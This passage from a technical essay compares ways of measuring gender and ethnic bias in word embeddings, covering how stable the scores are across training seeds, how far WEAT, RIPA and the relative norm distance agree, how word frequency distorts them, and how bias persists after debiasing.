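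The relative norm distance should benefit from averaging in the same way, so its rankings should be about as stable as those of an averaged projection. However, changing the group words can also change the lengths of the group vectors, which moves the zero point, so the signs of scores near zero may be less stable.

Human ratings offer another way to reduce noise in a direction. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) combines the usual word pairs with people's ratings of where some words fall on the scale. The resulting directions predicted ratings of size, danger, formality and complexity markedly better than directions built from word pairs alone. This approach needs living raters, so a historian studying texts from 1910 could use it only by assuming that meanings have stayed the same.

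### Training the embedding again

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained skip-gram and GloVe on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history. They trained each of the six combinations of algorithm and corpus with 32 random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, and so produced 192 embeddings. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and the same measures as Zhang and colleagues. They again left out the relative norm distance, although their target words included the occupations and adjectives of Garg and colleagues.

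Du and colleagues measured stability across random seeds with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that is not due to the seed and has a maximum of 1. The correlation was above 0.6 for most words and most gender pairs, whichever measure they used. With skip-gram on Wikipedia, it fell below 0.5 for 0.01% of 10,000 common English words and for 0.1% of the full vocabulary, which includes many rare words.

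For a single word, however, this statistic compares the variation between seeds with the variation between gender pairs. A word can therefore look reliable even if its score changes greatly from pair to pair, because the seed matters little by comparison. The result shows that the choice of pair usually matters more than the seed, but a word's score may still be imprecise.

The measures hardly differed in stability. The choice of measure accounted for 0.4% of the variation in reliability between words, while the training method accounted for 18%. RIPA's reliability was only 0.01 lower than the projection's. For gender, the relative norm distance ranks words almost exactly as the word association score does, so the two rankings should be about equally stable from run to run.

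A smaller test also suggests that stability depends on the training method. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) trained three embeddings with each of several methods on a sample of Wikipedia. WEAT results were most stable with fastText and least stable with word2vec.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the 23 pairs agree well enough to be averaged. They used Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent a set of test items is, and usually found values above 0.7, the conventional minimum. This need not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because alpha rises with the number of items. With 23 pairs of equal variance, it reaches 0.7 when the average correlation between two pairs is only 0.09. An acceptable alpha therefore supports using the average but is weak evidence that any single pair is reliable.

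The same test gave more varied results for lists of target words. Caliskan and colleagues' eight mathematics words were consistent in the science forum but often inconsistent in the history forum, where consistency also varied greatly with the training method and the measure. A list that describes a single topic in one body of text may therefore not do so in another.

### Do the measures agree with one another?

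Du and colleagues conclude that the measures generally "fail to agree with one another", because the intraclass correlations between them were low. But they also report high Pearson correlations: 0.92 between the projection and RIPA, 0.90 between the projection and the neighbourhood measure, and 0.84 between RIPA and the neighbourhood measure.

Differences of scale could explain the contradiction. Du and colleagues used an intraclass correlation, which falls when two sets of scores have different spreads, even if the scores lie exactly on a straight line. In the Google News data of Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.053 for the projection and 0.239 for RIPA. With those spreads, a Pearson correlation of 0.92 gives an intraclass correlation of 0.39. Du and colleagues say that measures should agree in "normalised magnitude", but their formula doesn't put the scores on one scale.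 If they used the original scales, their low figures would mostly mean that researchers can't compare the sizes of RIPA and projection scores.

### Ranking whole embeddings

*WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, 2020) presents a framework to help people choose the least biased of several embeddings for a program. The framework applies several measures to the same embeddings, averages the absolute scores over many sets of words and ranks the embeddings from least to most biased. The paper provides the most direct published comparison of the relative norm distance with WEAT across embeddings.

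| Embedding (1 = least biased) | Gender, WEAT | Gender, relative norm distance | Ethnicity, WEAT | Ethnicity, relative norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, debiased for gender | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Numberbatch | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| fastText, Wikipedia and news | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Google News | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
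| LexVec, web pages | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

Badilla and colleagues found that the measures agreed well for gender and much less for ethnicity and religion. Based on these ranks of seven embeddings, Spearman's correlation between WEAT and the relative norm distance is 0.61 for gender and 0.32 for ethnicity. With so few embeddings, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so even the agreement for gender is uncertain. The relative norm distance agreed better with Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), with correlations of 0.89 for gender and 0.75 for ethnicity. RNSB trains a classifier on positive and negative words and measures how evenly the classifier assigns negative sentiment to the groups.

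The relative norm distance ranked the seven embeddings in the same order for gender and ethnicity, and almost the same order for religion. This is probably because the scores partly reflect the length of the vectors, although one embedding could also be the least biased on all three. Doubling every vector in an embedding doubles every relative norm distance but leaves every cosine unchanged. Garg and colleagues avoided this by scaling all word vectors to length 1, a step that Badilla and colleagues don't mention.

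The two Google News embeddings support this explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected one of them for gender, which shouldn't have removed much ethnic or religious bias. WEAT's scores barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52 for ethnicity and from 1.04 to 1.05 for religion. But the relative norm distance fell from 0.15 to 0.03 for ethnicity and from 0.20 to 0.03 for religion. The correction included scaling every vector to length 1, which could have caused most of the fall.

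The disagreement between embeddings is therefore compatible with the high correlations that Garg and colleagues found within single embeddings after scaling. WEAT can also differ from the relative norm distance even when the word scores agree, because WEAT subtracts one target list's scores from another's.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (2021) used the framework to compare these measures on two English and two Hindi embeddings. Google News scored highest on WEAT (0.64, against 0.27 for a general Hindi embedding), but the Hindi embedding scored highest on the relative norm distance (0.17, against 0.11 for Google News). *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) applied the relative norm distance, WEAT and RNSB to emoji with light and dark skin tones. Scaling all vectors to length 1 first would remove one cause of disagreement in such comparisons.

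### How word frequency changes the scores

The frequency of a target word can affect its score, as the frequency of names affected the results of van Loon and colleagues. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, scored the whole vocabulary of several embeddings with the word association score. In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and newswire, about the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News embedding, the effect was small except among the 100 most frequent words, which leaned strongly male.

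To test whether frequent words really occur in more male contexts, Valentini and colleagues trained new embeddings on English Wikipedia and on five copies of it with all the words in random order. Each word in the copies kept its frequency but lost its context, so an ideal measure would find no bias. With both skip-gram and GloVe, frequent words in the shuffled copies still showed a male bias, which grew with frequency.

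They suggest the cause is that the group words differ in frequency. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times. If embeddings place words of similar frequency closer together, common words will end up nearer to "he" than to "she".

The experiment shows that frequency alone can create a bias score, but not how much of a score in ordinary text comes from frequency, because the shuffled copies kept no other information. Valentini and colleagues also averaged each word's score over the five copies and reported each average lean as a multiple of the standard deviation. Averaging reduces random variation, which shrinks the standard deviation, so a small shift can look large on that scale.

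In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues removed random sentences containing the group word "he" until it occurred about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed at more than 3 million. They then scored 4,384 words by subtracting each word's cosine similarity with "he" from its cosine similarity with "she".

As "he" became rarer, the change in words' gender scores depended on the training method. With skip-gram, the scores of frequent words became more female, and other scores stayed about the same. With fastText, all scores became more female, and eventually every group of words had a female score on average. With GloVe, the scores of frequent words became more female and those of rare words more male, so "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". Experiments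 with "african" and "european" and with "rich" and "poor" gave similar patterns.

Cutting "he" from about 12 million occurrences to 10,000 is an extreme change, and each group had only one word. The ethnic comparison is more realistic, because names and ethnic labels can differ greatly in frequency. The effect found in fastText would mostly shift the zero point, while the effect found in GloVe would also change rankings and therefore correlations with a census. The frequency effect may be one reason Garg and colleagues' GloVe scores matched the workforce less well than their Google News scores.

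In the shuffled text, Valentini and colleagues found that similarity depended heavily on word frequency whether they calculated it from cosines or from Euclidean distances. They didn't calculate bias from distances, but the similarity result suggests that unequal group frequencies would affect the relative norm distance too.

Valentini and colleagues propose an alternative measure that uses word counts instead of an embedding. It calculates the log ratio that RIPA would measure if skip-gram fitted the counts perfectly, but for groups of words instead of one pair. In the shuffled text, it leaned slightly male at every frequency but showed no clear dependence on frequency. However, it is noisy for rare words and has the weakness of direct counts that Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated with "male nurse".

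### Uncertainty that averages hide

Group averages also hide how much individual words differ. Two lists can have the same average cosine even if the cosines are nearly equal in one and widely scattered in the other. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) argue that measures such as WEAT create false confidence by treating averages as single observations. They extend the criticism to Garg and colleagues, who average distances in a similar way.

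Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that cosines between neutral words have a standard deviation of about 0.08. If a target word's cosines vary that much within each group of 20 words, the difference between the two groups' average cosines has a standard error of 0.08 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.025. This rough estimate treats each group as a random sample of the words a researcher could have chosen. An occupation's score of 0.02 could then easily change sign with another reasonable list. Much of this error would shift similar occupations in the same direction, so their order is less likely to change than their signs.

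Their main demonstration is less convincing because the design they describe can't produce the result they report. They simulated WEAT with 16 target words and two lists of eight group words, drawing all the cosines from one distribution so that no bias existed. One unusual sample had an effect size of 1.27, and they report that about 38% of 10,000 further samples were at least as extreme. Without bias, the effect size has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so only about 1% of samples should be that extreme.

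WEAT's significance test is therefore less prone to misleading results than the simulation suggests. But the test reshuffles the target words while keeping the group words fixed, so a small p-value doesn't show that other group words would have given the same result.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose fitting a model to every individual cosine distance. The model estimates an average distance for each group word and an overall average, each with a range of plausible values. They also add control lists of neutral words and of ordinary words about people. In three embeddings, the ranges were wide, and words for religions were generally no closer to their own stereotypes than to those about other religions. In a Reddit embedding, gender words were at a distance of about 0.6 from stereotypes of both genders and about 0.9 from the control lists.

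The controls are useful because they show that closeness to a stereotype isn't enough to establish bias. But the model probably overstates the uncertainty of a difference between groups. Subtracting one cosine from another removes the closeness that all words for people share. The model has no term for the individual stereotype word, so this shared part remains as noise. A better model would estimate the difference for each target word and still allow for the choice of group words.

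### What remains after the gender direction is gone

All the changes so far leave the embedding's gender information in place. Gonen and Goldberg tested what happens after a correction removes the part that a projection can measure. They used Bolukbasi and colleagues' corrected version of the Google News embedding, and GN-GloVe, a 2018 embedding trained to concentrate gender in one number of each vector so that users can drop that number.

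"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original projections, excluding words gendered by definition, and sorted their corrected vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original male and female groups for 92.5% of the words in the corrected Google News embedding and 85.6% in GN-GloVe. Before correction, the figures were 99.9% and 100%.

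In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words correctly predicted the original direction of 89% of 4,000 other words in the corrected Google News embedding and 97% in GN-GloVe. The neighbourhood measure also changed little. For occupations in Google News, the correlation between the original projection and the number of male neighbours fell from 0.75 to 0.61 after correction.

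A projection measures a word vector along only one direction. Suppose the first number in a vector represents gender and the second separates care and office work from mechanical work. "Nurse" is at (0.3, 0.9), "receptionist" at (0.3, 0.8) and "mechanic" at (−0.3, −0.9). Setting the first number to zero gives all three words a gender projection of zero. But "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and far from "mechanic", so the second number still predicts which gender each word was originally associated with.

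The relative norm distance fails in the same way. If the women's group vector is (0.5, 0) and the men's is (−0.5, 0), the corrected "nurse" at (0, 0.9) is 1.03 from both, so its score is also zero. More generally, Bolukbasi and colleagues' correction makes neutral words equally far from both members of chosen gender pairs. If all the group words come from those pairs, the group vectors have equal lengths and every neutral word has a relative norm distance of zero, however the words cluster.

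James and Alvarez-Melis (2019), in *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, found the same split between measures in a fastText embedding. Removing the projection reduced the average absolute RIPA from 2.895 to 0.096, but a version of the neighbourhood measure, for which 0 means an even balance of male and female neighbours, barely changed (0.323 before and 0.328 after). A correction aimed at the neighbours reduced the neighbourhood score to 0.083 but left RIPA at 1.705. Combining a correction for neighbours with one for gender pairs reduced the neighbourhood score to 0.034 and RIPA to 0.372.

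It is less clear how much of the remaining clustering is bias. In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell (2023) point out that nobody knows how far apart stereotyped words ought to be, since a word's ordinary meaning can help predict its stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg's most gendered words include "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "training camp" and "teammates" on the other. A good embedding should separate clothing and childbirth from sport even if it contains no stereotypes.

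George and colleagues therefore test for specific *indirect stereotypes*, such as "engineer" being closer to "handsome" than to "sentimental". Because writers use "engineer" and "handsome" more often for men, the two words can become associated even in sentences that don't mention gender. They still use WEAT, but replace words such as "he" and "she" with stereotyped adjectives and occupations. A researcher could make the same substitution in a projection or the relative norm distance, since both miss this bias only when all their group words are explicitly gendered.
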